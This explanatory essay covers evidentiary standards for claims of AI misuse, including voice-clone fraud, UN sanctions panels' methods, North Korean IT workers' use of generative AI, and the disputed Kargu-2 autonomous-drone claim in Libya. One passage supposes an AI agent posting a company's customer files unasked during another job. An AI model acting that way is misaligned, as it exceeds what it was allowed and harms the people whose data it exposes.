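# Evidentiary standards for documenting AI misuse in conflict and crime

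## What a claim of AI misuse asserts and how proof is graded

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system, by a person, a group or a state, to cause unlawful or serious harm. Allegations of it arise in wars and criminal cases, such as claims that a militia sent a drone that picked its own target, a fraudster cloned a voice, or a government office faked a video. The people who make these allegations include United Nations investigators, police officers, journalists, company security teams and anonymous insiders. They work under very different evidentiary standards, which are the rules for how sure they must be before stating something as fact and how much of their evidence they must show. Most of these standards are older than the AI systems in question, and they deal mainly with whether an event happened and who was responsible. Whether AI was involved is a newer question and often harder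 to answer.

### The seven elements of a claim

In *When your voice is no longer proof*, Seth (2026) reports that a 67-year-old man in Kolkata took a call from someone who sounded exactly like Ajoy, an acquaintance. The caller said a relative was in a private hospital and urgently needed money. In Seth's account, the man sent Rs 95,990 in less than an hour, then contacted the real Ajoy, who had never called. Seth presents the case as a warning about AI voice cloning, in which software generates speech that closely resembles a real person's.

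To call this a case of AI misuse is to make several claims at once, and each needs its own proof.

| Element | What it asserts in the Kolkata case | What could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Someone rang the man posing as Ajoy, and he sent money | Phone and bank records |
| Harm | He lost Rs 95,990 | Bank records |
| AI's involvement | Software generated the voice | A recording that examiners can test; cloned audio on the caller's devices |
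| System's identity | A particular product generated it | The vendor's account logs; software on the caller's devices |
| Actor | A particular person or gang placed the call | Tracing the phone number and the receiving account |
| Intent | The caller meant to trick him out of the money | The false hospital story, together with Ajoy's denial |
| Causal contribution | The cloned voice is why he paid | His own account of why he believed the caller; comparison with similar frauds done without AI |

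The bank record establishes the loss, including the amount, the time and the account that received the money, but it doesn't show how the caller produced the voice. In Seth's account, the evidence of AI is that the caller sounded like Ajoy, which can have other causes. The caller may have been a good mimic, or may have given Ajoy's name over a poor line to a worried listener who assumed the voice was his. Cloning may still be the best explanation, but it is an inference from one man's memory of a phone call.

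Causal contribution is easy to overlook. Impostors were taking money with hospital stories long before anyone could clone a voice, so proving that the voice was cloned would not establish whether the man would have paid without it. One piece of evidence can also support several elements. A laptop holding a synthetic copy of Ajoy's voice would be strong evidence that AI was involved, which system was used, who used it and what they intended. A prosecutor could, however, win a fraud conviction without proving anything about AI.

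"Misuse" implies intent, which distinguishes it from malfunction. In a malfunction, the system fails to do what its user wanted, as when a camera system mistakes a tractor for a tank. Somebody may have been negligent, but nobody intended the harm. An AI agent, meaning software that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, may also take a harmful step that no one asked for. From outside, all of these can look the same. If a company's customer files turn up on a public website, an employee may have told an agent to leak them, faulty software may have exposed them, or the agent may have posted them unasked during another job. Only evidence of what a human instructed (prompts, logs, messages, testimony) can separate these explanations, so tracing the leak to an AI system does not by itself show misuse.

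### The ladder of standards

A standard of proof sets how convinced an investigator must be before stating something as a finding. The standard is generally higher when the consequences for the accused are worse.

Reasonable suspicion is the lowest standard of proof. American police need it to stop and question someone. Commissions of inquiry, the temporary bodies that investigate atrocities for the UN, have used it to identify possible perpetrators. *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, the UN human rights office's 2015 guidance, collects the wording they used. The Darfur commission of 2004 required reliable material, consistent with other verified circumstances, tending to show that a person "may reasonably be suspected" of involvement in a crime. A finding at this level justifies little beyond further investigation.

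The next higher standard is "reasonable grounds to believe". The commission on North Korea, set up in 2013, asked whether it had reliable information from which a "reasonable and ordinarily prudent person" would have reason to believe that the event occurred. The Syria commission used the same standard to decide which incidents to describe in its reports, and judges at the International Criminal Court apply it before they issue an arrest warrant. It differs less from the standard below it, "reasonable suspicion", than the names suggest, so a reader learns more from the definitions than from the labels. A UN team that mapped atrocities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo adopted "reasonable suspicion" for events and defined it as a reliable body of material, consistent with other verified circumstances, tending to show that they happened. The Syria commission's definition of "reasonable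 grounds" is almost the same.

Balance of probabilities means more likely than not. Civil courts use this standard to award damages. Commissions of inquiry adopt it less often, though the 2011 Libya commission did. The UN office also lists the 2010 mission on Israel's interception of an aid flotilla under this standard, although the mission's members wrote that they "felt sure" of their conclusions, which seems to imply much more certainty than the standard requires.

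Clear and convincing evidence is a standard between the civil and criminal ones. American courts require it before committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will, which is more serious than a dispute over money but is not a criminal conviction. Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, the highest standard. Commissions of inquiry do not use that standard because they do not establish guilt.

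The UN office accepts that a commission's choice of standard may depend on the information it can access, and asks each commission to name and explain its standard in its report. The panels of experts that monitor UN sanctions, however, follow ad hoc and flexible evidentiary standards, according to *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024).

Citing a finding in a setting that requires stronger proof does not make the finding better proven. A statement that meets the "reasonable grounds" standard may fall far short of what a conviction requires. In the *Katanga* case, judges at the International Criminal Court observed that human rights investigators work under different rules from criminal investigators, and that their reports rest essentially on oral testimony, some of it hearsay, and conceal their sources' identities.

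The elements of a single claim can also meet different standards of proof. In the Kolkata case, the bank record could prove the loss to the criminal standard, while the AI's involvement remained a suspicion. A headline announcing that an AI voice clone stole Rs 95,990 makes the use of AI seem as certain as the loss.

### Grading sources and judgements

A standard of proof applies to a finding, but investigators also need to grade each piece of information behind it. The oldest grading scheme still in wide use is the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence devised during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. It gives each item a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the likely truth of its content. According to *Admiralty Scale*, the letters run from A, for a completely reliable source, down to E, for an unreliable one, while F means that the grader cannot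 judge the source. The numbers run from 1, for information that other sources confirm, through 3, for something possibly true, down to 5, for something improbable, while 6 means that the grader cannot judge whether it is true.

The two scales are separate because the quality of a source does not always match the accuracy of its information. The United Nations office's model form for recording a document also separates the two. In its example, a union official hands over a confidential report on prison conditions. The investigator rates the source "medium" because the official has inside access but also a possible bias, and notes on a separate line that the document seems authentic and may need more corroboration.

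The victim in the Kolkata case has no track record as a source, so the code rates him F, which does not imply that he is dishonest. His statement that he sent the money is F1 once the bank confirms it. His belief that a machine made the voice is perhaps F3. These statements from the same interview get different grades because he was in a position to know about the payment but not how the voice was produced. A single grade for "the victim's account", or for a newspaper article about it, would hide this difference.

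In practice, graders struggle to keep the scales separate. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), reviewing earlier research on the code, report that people mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, which suggests that their trust in the source affects how they judge the content. People who receive the codes also interpret them inconsistently. In a 1975 study, US army captains did two tasks that used the same codes, and about a third of their answers were ambiguous or contradictory across the tasks. The code is useful as a discipline for graders, but it measures reliability and credibility poorly.

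American intelligence agencies separate a different pair of things: how likely a conclusion is, and how good the basis for it is. The rule stands in a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually cited as ICD 203. The standards date from 2007, and the most recent revision that ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* lists is from June 2023. In the 2015 text, analysts who express likelihood in words must choose from a fixed scale:

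| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the source material. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For the Kolkata call, an analyst might write: "The voice was probably synthetic. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one listener's memory and no recording." ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and to assess plausible alternatives. Here that would mean considering whether a person imitated the voice before concluding that a machine generated it.

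In a paper written in 2019 and released five years later, researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), which is part of the US intelligence community, complained that the directive had never defined confidence levels, so each agency used its own criteria and "moderate" seemed to have become the default. They also showed that likelihood and confidence constrain each other. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that an invasion is probable, but not with low confidence that it is almost certain, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. The most useful part of a confidence statement is the reasons given for the confidence level.

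Numerical bands also help investigators assess a claim with several parts. Suppose an investigator puts the AI's involvement, the actor and the intent at 80 per cent each, the top of "likely". If the three are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, which is a roughly even chance. They are seldom independent, and depending on how they are related, the true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. It can never exceed the probability of the least likely part.

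### Independent corroboration

Corroboration is support for a claim from a second source that does not depend on the first. The United Nations office tells investigators to aim for two further independent and reliable sources for each piece of information. It accepts one further source if the original is primary and reliable, and this can be the investigator's own observation, such as seeing scars that fit an account of torture. If even one is unavailable, as is often the case with sexual violence, investigators may check the details of the account against what they know of the incident and the pattern of similar ones.

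The combined strength of several reports depends mostly on whether they are independent. Suppose a report is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. One such report multiplies the odds on the claim by four, and a second, from someone who found out separately, raises the factor to sixteen. Ten newspaper articles that repeat the first report leave the factor at four, because they all rely on the same source.

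PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that the FBI's internet crime centre received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that "contained references to" AI, with reported losses of $893 million. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the same total and adds that $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams was "confirmed" to be AI-assisted. Both articles rely on the same FBI report, so they are not independent evidence, and the report itself counts what complainants wrote. A complaint that mentions AI is evidence that someone suspected AI, so "confirmed" is too strong a word. However, the FBI thinks its figures may be too low, and a victim who never noticed the AI would have had no reason to mention it.

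The remedy is to trace a claim back to its original source. *Show Your Work*, by pangearesearch, quotes a companion directive that requires American analysts to cite "the most original source" they can use. Sometimes that source is unnamed. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* attributes its account of €95 million leaving an Italian bank to unnamed people familiar with the matter. If a second outlet also cited unnamed people, readers could not tell whether they were the same ones.

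Corroboration also has to support the specific claim in dispute. The Kolkata man's bank is independent of him and confirms the payment, but this doesn't strengthen his account of the voice.

### Provenance, chain of custody and disclosure

Provenance is the documented origin of an item and its history since. The United Nations office wants investigators to record, at a minimum, when and where they obtained a piece of information, from whom, who received it, and any notes on its origin and validity, all under a unique number. Chain of custody is the narrower record of who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. Commissions of inquiry generally photograph physical objects and leave them in place. They may take an object that might otherwise disappear, but they must then document its handling, transport and storage.

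An item can have a perfect chain of custody but little provenance. Suppose an investigator downloads a voice message from a public chat group, logs it and seals the copy. From then on, a court can be confident that it is hearing the file the investigator found, but it still doesn't know who made the file or whether the speaker is a person or a program. OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) notes that lawyers must typically establish both authenticity and chain of custody before a court will admit open-source (publicly available) material.

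Disclosure is what an investigator reveals about the evidence to readers, the accused or a court. It conflicts with the protection of sources. The UN office bars commissions from sharing what a source told them without that person's informed consent, and warns that the information may identify the person even with the name removed. Some disclosure is usually still possible. ODNI has its analysts describe a source's access, motivation, expertise and possible bias. A police force that announces "AI was used" could similarly state, without naming anyone, whether the conclusion came from a laboratory test, a suspect's confession or the victim's impression of the voice.

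## How United Nations sanctions panels establish facts

When the UN Security Council imposes an arms embargo or orders states to freeze someone's assets, a committee of all fifteen Council members administers the measures. Early committees struggled to monitor compliance from New York. The Council now also sets up a panel of experts for most sanctions regimes, a small independent group that investigates breaches and reports to the committee or the Council. By Kapoor's count, nine such bodies assisted ten of the fourteen committees in June 2024, some of them called a "group of experts" or "monitoring team".

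Panel members are specialists in fields such as finance, counter-terrorism or human rights. The UN hires them as consultants, usually for a year at a time, and they do not represent their governments. They write to states and companies, travel to the region, interview suspects and search databases. They have no subpoena power, so they depend on public information and what others choose to give them.

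A panel can recommend that the committee put a person or company on a sanctions list, but the committee decides. Being named in a report can have serious effects even without a listing, and a panel's findings can start criminal proceedings. Kapoor gives several examples. In 2000 the panel on Angola named private companies and sitting heads of state as sanctions breakers. In 2012 the experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Rwanda of violating an arms embargo, and the United States, Sweden, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the European Union suspended aid to Rwanda. A Dutch court noted in a 2017 criminal judgment that the defendant had appeared "in a negative sense" in a panel's report on Sierra Leone seventeen years earlier.

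### The 2006 guidelines

Report S/2006/997 is the closest thing panels have to a common rulebook. It came from a working group of Council members on general issues of sanctions. Security Council Report's *Working Group on General Issues of Sanctions* (2006), a briefing by an organisation that follows the Council, reports that some members had strongly opposed parts of the group's earlier recommendations and the whole package had stalled. Under Greek leadership, the group produced a text that all members could accept.

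Its guidelines cover findings from the first source to corrections after publication. Panels should identify their sources as far as possible, so that readers can judge each source's access and motives. They should rely on documents they have verified as genuine. Wherever possible, they should also observe the evidence in person and photograph it, so that they don't have to rely on someone else's account.

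Many people will speak to a panel only in confidence. The working group allowed for this, but wanted panels to check what confidential sources told them against independent sources. This matters because readers can't do the checking themselves if they don't know who the source was. Panels should also describe their methodology in their reports, which most now do, according to Kapoor.

In fairness, a panel should give those it intends to name an opportunity to reply. This also helps accuracy, since a ship's owner may hold a document that explains a suspicious voyage. The panel should correct any published finding that turns out to be wrong. It should also put its evidence in annexes, where a government or a prosecutor can examine it without relying on the panel's summary.

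These best practices are not binding. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1732 (2006)* only "takes note with interest" of them and asks the Council's subsidiary bodies to take note as well.

### The Libya panel's working rules

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) is a good example of the guidelines in use. It covers October 2019 to January 2021, when foreign states were arming both sides of the civil war. Most of its 548 pages are annexes, and Annex 3 sets out the methodology.

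The panel prefers physical inspection. Where it cannot inspect, it looks for multiple independent sources and gives more weight to first-hand witnesses and the principal actors in an event. It reads social media for leads but uses nothing from it as evidence unless multiple independent or technical sources, including eyewitnesses, support it. It accepts public statements that officials make through official channels, and mobile phone records from service providers, as factual unless contrary facts emerge. This seems too generous to officials, who are probably telling the truth when they admit a shipment but have a strong motive to lie when they deny one or accuse the other side.

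The six experts try to reach consensus. If they can't, they adopt a text only when five of them agree, and they recommend someone for sanctions only when all six agree. The stricter rule applies to the decision that can cause more harm. These thresholds measure agreement rather than the strength of the evidence, which can be weak even when all six experts agree.

The most detailed rules concern explosive weapons used against civilians. The panel requires at least three of ten types of source:

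- two or more eyewitnesses or victims
- a person or organisation that investigated the incident independently
- death and medical certificates, or published UN figures where casualties are many
- technical evidence, such as pictures of the crater, blast damage and fragments
- satellite imagery
- other organisations' investigation reports
- other documents that bear on the account, such as a factory manual proving that a plant could not have made the weapon
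- local sources who can check specific facts on the ground
- statements by the party responsible
- open-source information

For technical evidence, the panel collects images from at least two unrelated sources. When it has to use pictures found online, it shows them to eyewitnesses or checks them for pixel distortion.

Counting source types is easy for a panel to apply and for a reader to check, but three types need not be three independent sources. If one charity investigates an air strike, its staff count under the second type, its written report under the sixth, and perhaps its web page under the tenth. The panel may never have counted this way, but the rule as written would allow it.

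The panel normally lets those it names respond directly. It may withhold that opportunity if a warning would cut off or endanger its sources, put the experts at risk, seriously damage humanitarian access or lead someone to move assets. It may also do so for any other reason that is demonstrably "reasonable and justifiable", which gives it wide discretion. In practice, it offered a chance to reply in "the majority of incidents", but not all.

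Appendix C, on violations of the laws of war and human rights, gives two standards of proof in consecutive sentences. The first sentence requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that an incident occurred as described and, based on multiple corroborating sources, that the identified perpetrator was responsible. The second requires proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is far stricter, so they cannot both be right. The higher standard cannot apply only to the perpetrator's responsibility, because the first sentence already covers that. The appendix also states that the panel could not visit Libya, while the body of the report records a visit in late November 2020, so some of the wording may be left over from an earlier draft or report.

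The UN Panel of Experts on Libya says it kept to the "highest achievable standard of proof". What is achievable depends on the investigators' access, so this is not a fixed threshold. To judge how sure the panel was, a reader has to look at the evidence for each finding.

The panel's work on individual cases is often more careful than this methodology suggests. In December 2020 news media reported on a leaked document that purported to show that 1,200 members of a Sudanese paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces, had arrived at an air base in Jufrah, in central Libya. The panel compared it with a genuine document and rejected it because the emblem was black instead of yellow, there were more than nine watermarks instead of one, and the office in the header did not match the office that had signed. The force's own spokesman, who had an obvious interest in discrediting the document, had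 also presented evidence of forgery, but anyone who compares the two papers can see the discrepancies. The panel also found, from confidential sources with detailed knowledge, that the force had sent about 700 fighters to Jufrah in the summer of 2019. An event described in a forged document may still have happened in some form.

The panel also distinguished what a party did from what it knew. A Japanese-operated ship carried more than 600 civilian four-wheel-drive vehicles to one of the warring sides, which could mount weapons on them. The panel treated the delivery as "technical non-compliance" because the company could not reasonably have known at the time that it was breaching the embargo. When the panel listed weapons by country of manufacture, it warned that the manufacturing country was not necessarily involved in the transfer. The same caution would suit claims about AI misuse, because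 the developer of a system is usually not the person who misused it.

### The Bana shipment

Smugglers made sea deliveries hard for the panel to investigate. Crews stopped unloading during the ninety minutes a day when commercial satellites had daylight coverage of the ports, or worked only at night. They also used containers to hide the cargo. Both warring sides had cracked down on social media, which deprived investigators of casual photographs that people might otherwise have posted.

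The panel responded with a set of indicators typical of an arms delivery, and it classed a ship as of interest only if the ship met several of them. The MV Bana, a Lebanese-flagged ship, met ten, as many as any vessel in the report. These indicators justify an investigation but cannot show what was in the hold, so the case depends on several further layers of evidence.

| Part of the claim | What the panel reports |
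|---|---|
| The ship | The Bana, with its International Maritime Organization number, 7920857 |
| The delivery | Ten indicators of an arms delivery |
| The cargo | ACV-15 armoured vehicles and Firtina T-155 self-propelled howitzers, with a separate annex for each |
| The recipient | The Government of National Accord in Tripoli, whose forces later used T-155s to break out of the city and trained on them at Tajura |
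| Those responsible | Med Wave Shipping as owner, African Mediterranean Lines as operator, and Turkey for the transfer of the weapons |

The layers of evidence support one another because they establish different facts, and an error in one would not necessarily affect the others. The ship's number matters because names and flags are easy to change. Another vessel on the list, the Ana, had taken a new name and displayed a false number. The later sightings of T-155 howitzers show that such guns reached government forces, but not which ship brought them. The link to the Bana therefore depends on the evidence about the ship and its cargo, which the panel sets out in the annexes.

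The UN Panel of Experts on Libya classes the Bana as a confirmed violator but counts "1, possibly 3, violations", so it does not treat one proven delivery as proof of the other two. The panel wrote to the home states of the owners and operators of all the listed ships, and was still waiting for several of them to reply when it published.

Other entries in the same tables rest on less evidence. For the transfer of a Turkish electronic jamming system, the panel cites confidential sources and no annex. For a type of Turkish drone, it gives a confidence level above 80 per cent, based on pictures of wreckage. The tables are more useful than the general statement about standards of proof because they let readers see that these findings are weaker than the one about the Bana.

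The Bana case is also unusually favourable because an investigator can recognise a howitzer by its shape, which is not possible with software. The tables list a Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. A photograph can identify the model but cannot show whether a person or a program chose the target.

### Criticisms, constraints and reforms

The most common complaint about panels is that their standards vary. Kapoor cites a former panel member who thinks investigations need something close to a "preponderance of evidence" (also called the balance of probabilities). The UN's Office of Legal Affairs reportedly advises two independent, verifiable sources for each allegation, but it is unclear how consistently panels follow this advice. Even within the North Korea panel, experts reportedly disagreed about whether their job was to document misdeeds, perhaps for later prosecutions, or to gather information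 neutrally.

A second criticism is that governments put pressure on panels. No state can force a panel to alter a report, but a specialist whom Kapoor consulted said that attempts to have claims weakened or strengthened are common, especially by the five permanent members of the Council. Any Council member can block an expert's appointment without giving a reason, and states have delayed reports that accused them or their partners. Permanent members can also use their veto. In 2023 Russia, which reportedly had military activities of its own in Mali, proposed dissolving the panel there and, when that failed, vetoed the renewal of the whole sanctions regime. Rwanda, which had no Council seat at the time, could not stop the publication of the 2012 allegations against it. Political pressure is therefore more likely to keep a powerful state's conduct out of the record than to add false claims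 about a weak state.

Due process is the most serious weakness for individuals and companies. Not everyone gets an opportunity to reply. A panel may also report that it is investigating someone, drop the case for lack of evidence and never say so in a later report, which leaves the person under suspicion in a permanent UN document. The working group's guideline on correction would address this, but nobody can enforce it.

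Some of these failings come from the conditions of the work. In 2017 militia members killed two experts of the Congo panel during field research in the Kasai region. Panels have had poor systems for storing sensitive material, which can make sources reluctant to share it, and they pass information to their successors haphazardly. They also wait a long time for answers. In 2016 the North Korea panel reported that states had left about 40 per cent of its requests unanswered, and the Libya panel had received no reply to 36 of the 91 letters it sent to states between October 2019 and February 2020, including all ten to Libya itself. The Libya panel found Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates in repeated breach of their duty to cooperate, after they failed to reply or gave no detailed information. This approach is sensible because it records a breach that the panel can prove, without treating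 silence as proof of smuggling.

In 2015 five governments sponsored a High-Level Review of UN sanctions. Its *Compendium* records that some panel members wanted clear, public methodologies, including evidentiary standards, partly because states might then share more information. Others feared that panels would lose their "dexterity" and independence under standard rules, since each works under a different mandate. States also asked for a way to correct or update reports after publication, and participants proposed better handovers, as well as contact groups for experts in the same field on different panels.

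A panel that cannot enter a country has to work differently from one that can, so the objection to standard rules holds for methods. It is a much weaker objection to stating a standard of proof, because a panel could keep all its flexibility and still tell readers which findings it considers more likely than not and which it considers beyond reasonable doubt. The Libya panel already does something close to this when it marks ships as "confirmed" or "highly probable".

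### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

The North Korea panel ended before adopting any of these reforms. Russia vetoed the resolution that would have continued the panel's work, as 860 AM The Answer's *North Korea has stolen billions in cryptocurrency and tech firm salaries* recounts, and the panel disbanded in April 2024, according to MLex's *North Korean cyber operations, IT worker activity laid out in monitoring report* (2025). The sanctions stayed in force. Later that year, eleven states set up a substitute outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

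Russia cannot veto the team, and the team's members can contribute intelligence that they might not have given to a UN panel. But the team is less independent than a UN panel, whose experts serve in a personal capacity, because the governments that supply its evidence also publish the findings and may act on them. The Korea Times (2026) reports in *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* that in October 2026 eleven countries and the European Union issued a statement highlighting the team's findings and welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean cyber activity and overseas workers. North Korea rejects the team as an American-backed body engaged in unlawful interference, according to *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026). This objection challenges the team's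 legitimacy but does not address the accuracy of particular findings.

The report most relevant to AI is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). It covers cryptocurrency theft and North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

*Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), by the North Korea research group 38 North, calls the MSMT's report one of the most comprehensive overviews of the country's cyber activity. This assessment is not fully independent, because the MSMT used 38 North's analysis of a misconfigured North Korean server.

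The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) drew on its members' own information, private companies' reporting and open sources. Security firms such as Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks contributed directly. The team says it checked the report's content against multiple sources, "lending high confidence to the assertions herein". A single confidence level is not very informative, because the evidence varies so much from page to page. Many footnotes read only "MSMT Participating State information", without naming the state or the kind of source. Where a footnote cites both a government and a company, a reader cannot tell whether one learned the fact from the other.

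Some of the team's findings are easy to examine. For the theft of $50 million from the cryptocurrency firm Radiant Capital in October 2024, the team cites the firm's own published account of how the thieves got in. In an annex, it also describes a script, found by a participating state, that works the same way as the one used against the firm. The team's figure of at least $1.19 billion stolen in 2024 includes only thefts that its members could attribute to North Korea "with a high degree of certainty".

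For the next report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team gave governments a version of the opportunity to reply. It notified 35 countries before publication and printed responses that gave new, substantive information about the workers or described action against them, so a simple denial might not have been printed. The team describes this step as one for governments and mentions no equivalent for the companies and individuals it names.

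Its account of corroboration is weaker than the 2025 account. The team concedes it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it cites, but argues that the content "corroborates the MSMT's understanding" of the labour programme. Reports that agree with what investigators already believe are not independent support, particularly if that belief came partly from similar reports.

In its 2025 report, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes a campaign called Wagemole, in which North Koreans use "generative artificial intelligence tools such as ChatGPT" to create fake identities and apply for remote jobs. The team attributes this information to Palo Alto Networks, which identified the campaign in November 2023. It also says that someone accidentally exposed evidence of the campaign on an account at GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The files included CVs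 under fake identities, scripts for introducing oneself and model answers to interview questions. The team credits a participating state for the information about these files.

The files are good evidence of a plan to deceive employers. They are much weaker evidence of AI use, because people can write false CVs and rehearsed answers without it. The link to North Korea is also tentative, since the team writes only that the account is "believed to be associated" with the country's hackers. If the government and the security firm were describing the same files, they count as a single source.

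In a later, more general passage, the team writes that IT workers "may rely on" AI-generated profile pictures, along with stolen identity documents and invented CVs. This describes a method without documenting a particular case. The team could turn it into a finding by printing one of the pictures in an annex, stating where it came from and explaining how an examiner concluded that software had made it. Evidence of which product a worker used would more likely come from the AI companies, which hold the account records.

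## Proving that a weapon selected its own target

A weapon selects its own target only if its software decides, after launch, what to hit. If the software flies a drone to a place that a person chose, or keeps it aimed at a vehicle that a person marked on a screen, a human has picked the target. The best-known claim that a weapon has selected its own target in war comes from the Libya panel's 2021 report. It concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, which is a small drone that can circle over an area before it dives at a target and explodes.

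### Two sentences about the Kargu-2

The claim is in paragraph 63 of the report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, in a passage on how Turkish equipment helped the Tripoli government drive back Khalifa Haftar, an eastern commander whose forces had attacked the city. The panel writes that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops and "remotely engaged" them. It then adds that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and calls this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

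Readers have drawn four different claims from these two sentences, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Claim | Evidence in the report |
|---|---|
| Kargu-2 drones were in Libya | A row in the table of arms transfers, with 27 May 2020 as the date of identification and Turkey as the responsible state; a one-page infographic in annex 30 |
| Government forces used them in the fighting | The general account in paragraphs 63 and 64, with no date, place or unit |
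| Someone had programmed them to attack without a data link | One sentence, with no source of its own |
| They attacked people in that mode | No described attack and no identified victim |

The panel most needed to show that the drones were in Libya, because sending them there breached the arms embargo whether or not they chose their own targets. The other three claims depend on footnote 43, which the panel attached to the heading of the whole passage. The footnote lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. These sources cover six paragraphs on the course of the war, so a reader can't tell which of them supports the sentence about programming. That sentence could be based on a confidential source who loaded the software himself, which would be strong evidence, or on an analyst's reading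 of the manufacturer's brochure, which would show only what the company advertised.

The wording is also ambiguous about which weapons carried out the attacks. Because of the "or", the sentence about retreating troops would be true even if piloted drones had carried out every attack, and "remotely engaged" suits a piloted drone better than one that acts alone. The panel goes a little further in paragraph 64, writing that both kinds of weapon subjected the retreating forces to "continual harassment". It does not state anywhere in the passage that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, and the phrase "significant casualties" in paragraph 64 refers to losses of Pantsir air defence systems.

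The panel's claim that the Kargu-2 was programmed to attack without a data link doesn't show that it selected its own targets. A soldier can lock a missile onto a tank before firing, and that missile may not need a data link afterwards either. The panel's table of transfers includes another loitering munition, the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar signals without an operator. Only the word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 looked for its own targets, and the panel doesn't explain what it meant by that word.

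The panel was more careful about other weapons. In paragraph 63, it writes that the government side had reconnaissance from one Turkish drone, the Bayraktar TB-2, and "probably" from another, the Anka, which it had identified from wreckage with more than 80 per cent confidence. For the Bana's cargo, the panel had written testimony from three crew members and photographs the crew took on board. The claim about the Kargu-2's programming has no such support and no "probably", so it reads as more certain than the claim that the Anka was present, although a drone's presence is far easier to establish than its programming.

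The most likely explanation is that the panel knew what the manufacturer had designed the drone to do and wrote as though its users in Libya had set it up that way. This is a guess, and the confidential sources may have known more.

### How the claim reached the headlines

The panel's report came out in March 2021, but it drew wide attention only in late May, when the analyst Zachary Kallenborn wrote about it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* quotes him as writing "If anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of its kind. bne IntelliNews also points out that the panel did not establish whether anyone died or whether the drone was in autonomous or manual mode. The panel had stated the programming as a fact but made no claim about deaths.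 Later headlines announced a killing that Kallenborn had raised only as a possibility.

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opens by stating that a drone "that can select and engage targets on its own" attacked soldiers in Libya. Strictly, the quoted phrase describes only what the drone could do, but most readers would take it to mean that the drone selected its own targets in this attack. The qualifications "if confirmed" and "may have" appear a few lines later.

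Headlines had less room for qualifications. Local stations ran an NPR story of 1 June 2021 under different headlines. The web address of KPBS's copy (2021) still carries the claim that Libya saw the first such killing, while WRVO's headline (2021) mentions no killing. The New York Times headline, preserved by News Sniffer, kept a "may" (*A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*), as did The Independent's (*Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*). Aviation Week's headline, "UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode", did not. Someone who saw only that headline would think the UN had established that the drones attacked autonomously.

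Reporters also gave the event a date. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) places the drone's likely use in March 2020, and bne IntelliNews writes of a "March 2020 skirmish". The panel describes the campaign in general terms and does not date any Kargu-2 attack. According to the panel, the Tripoli government's prime minister announced an offensive on 27 March, and the panel identified the drone on 27 May.

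Academic readers were more careful. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, refers to a "possible use" of such weapons and notes that the panel does not say for certain that they killed people. A Utrecht University blog points out that the story rested on just a few lines in a very long report.

Ozgur Guleryuz, chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone used autonomous technology to attack targets and stressed the role of "a manual operator pressing a button", according to The EurAsian Times. Shephard Media's headline, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, turns this into a denial that the drone could attack autonomously at all. That much broader claim is hard to reconcile with STM's own description of the product, which The Independent summarises as a drone that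 uses machine learning to select and engage targets. Like the coverage of the allegation, the coverage of the denial blurred the distinction between what a weapon can do and what its users did with it.

Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the claim. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he says that Turkish forces have a clear procedure for "issuing the final order", and TurDef complains that the allegations came from people whose names the panel kept confidential. The complaint is fair, but Demir's argument is weaker because a procedure in the Turkish armed forces does not establish what happened in Libya, where the panel describes the fighters as Libyan government forces with Turkish advisers.

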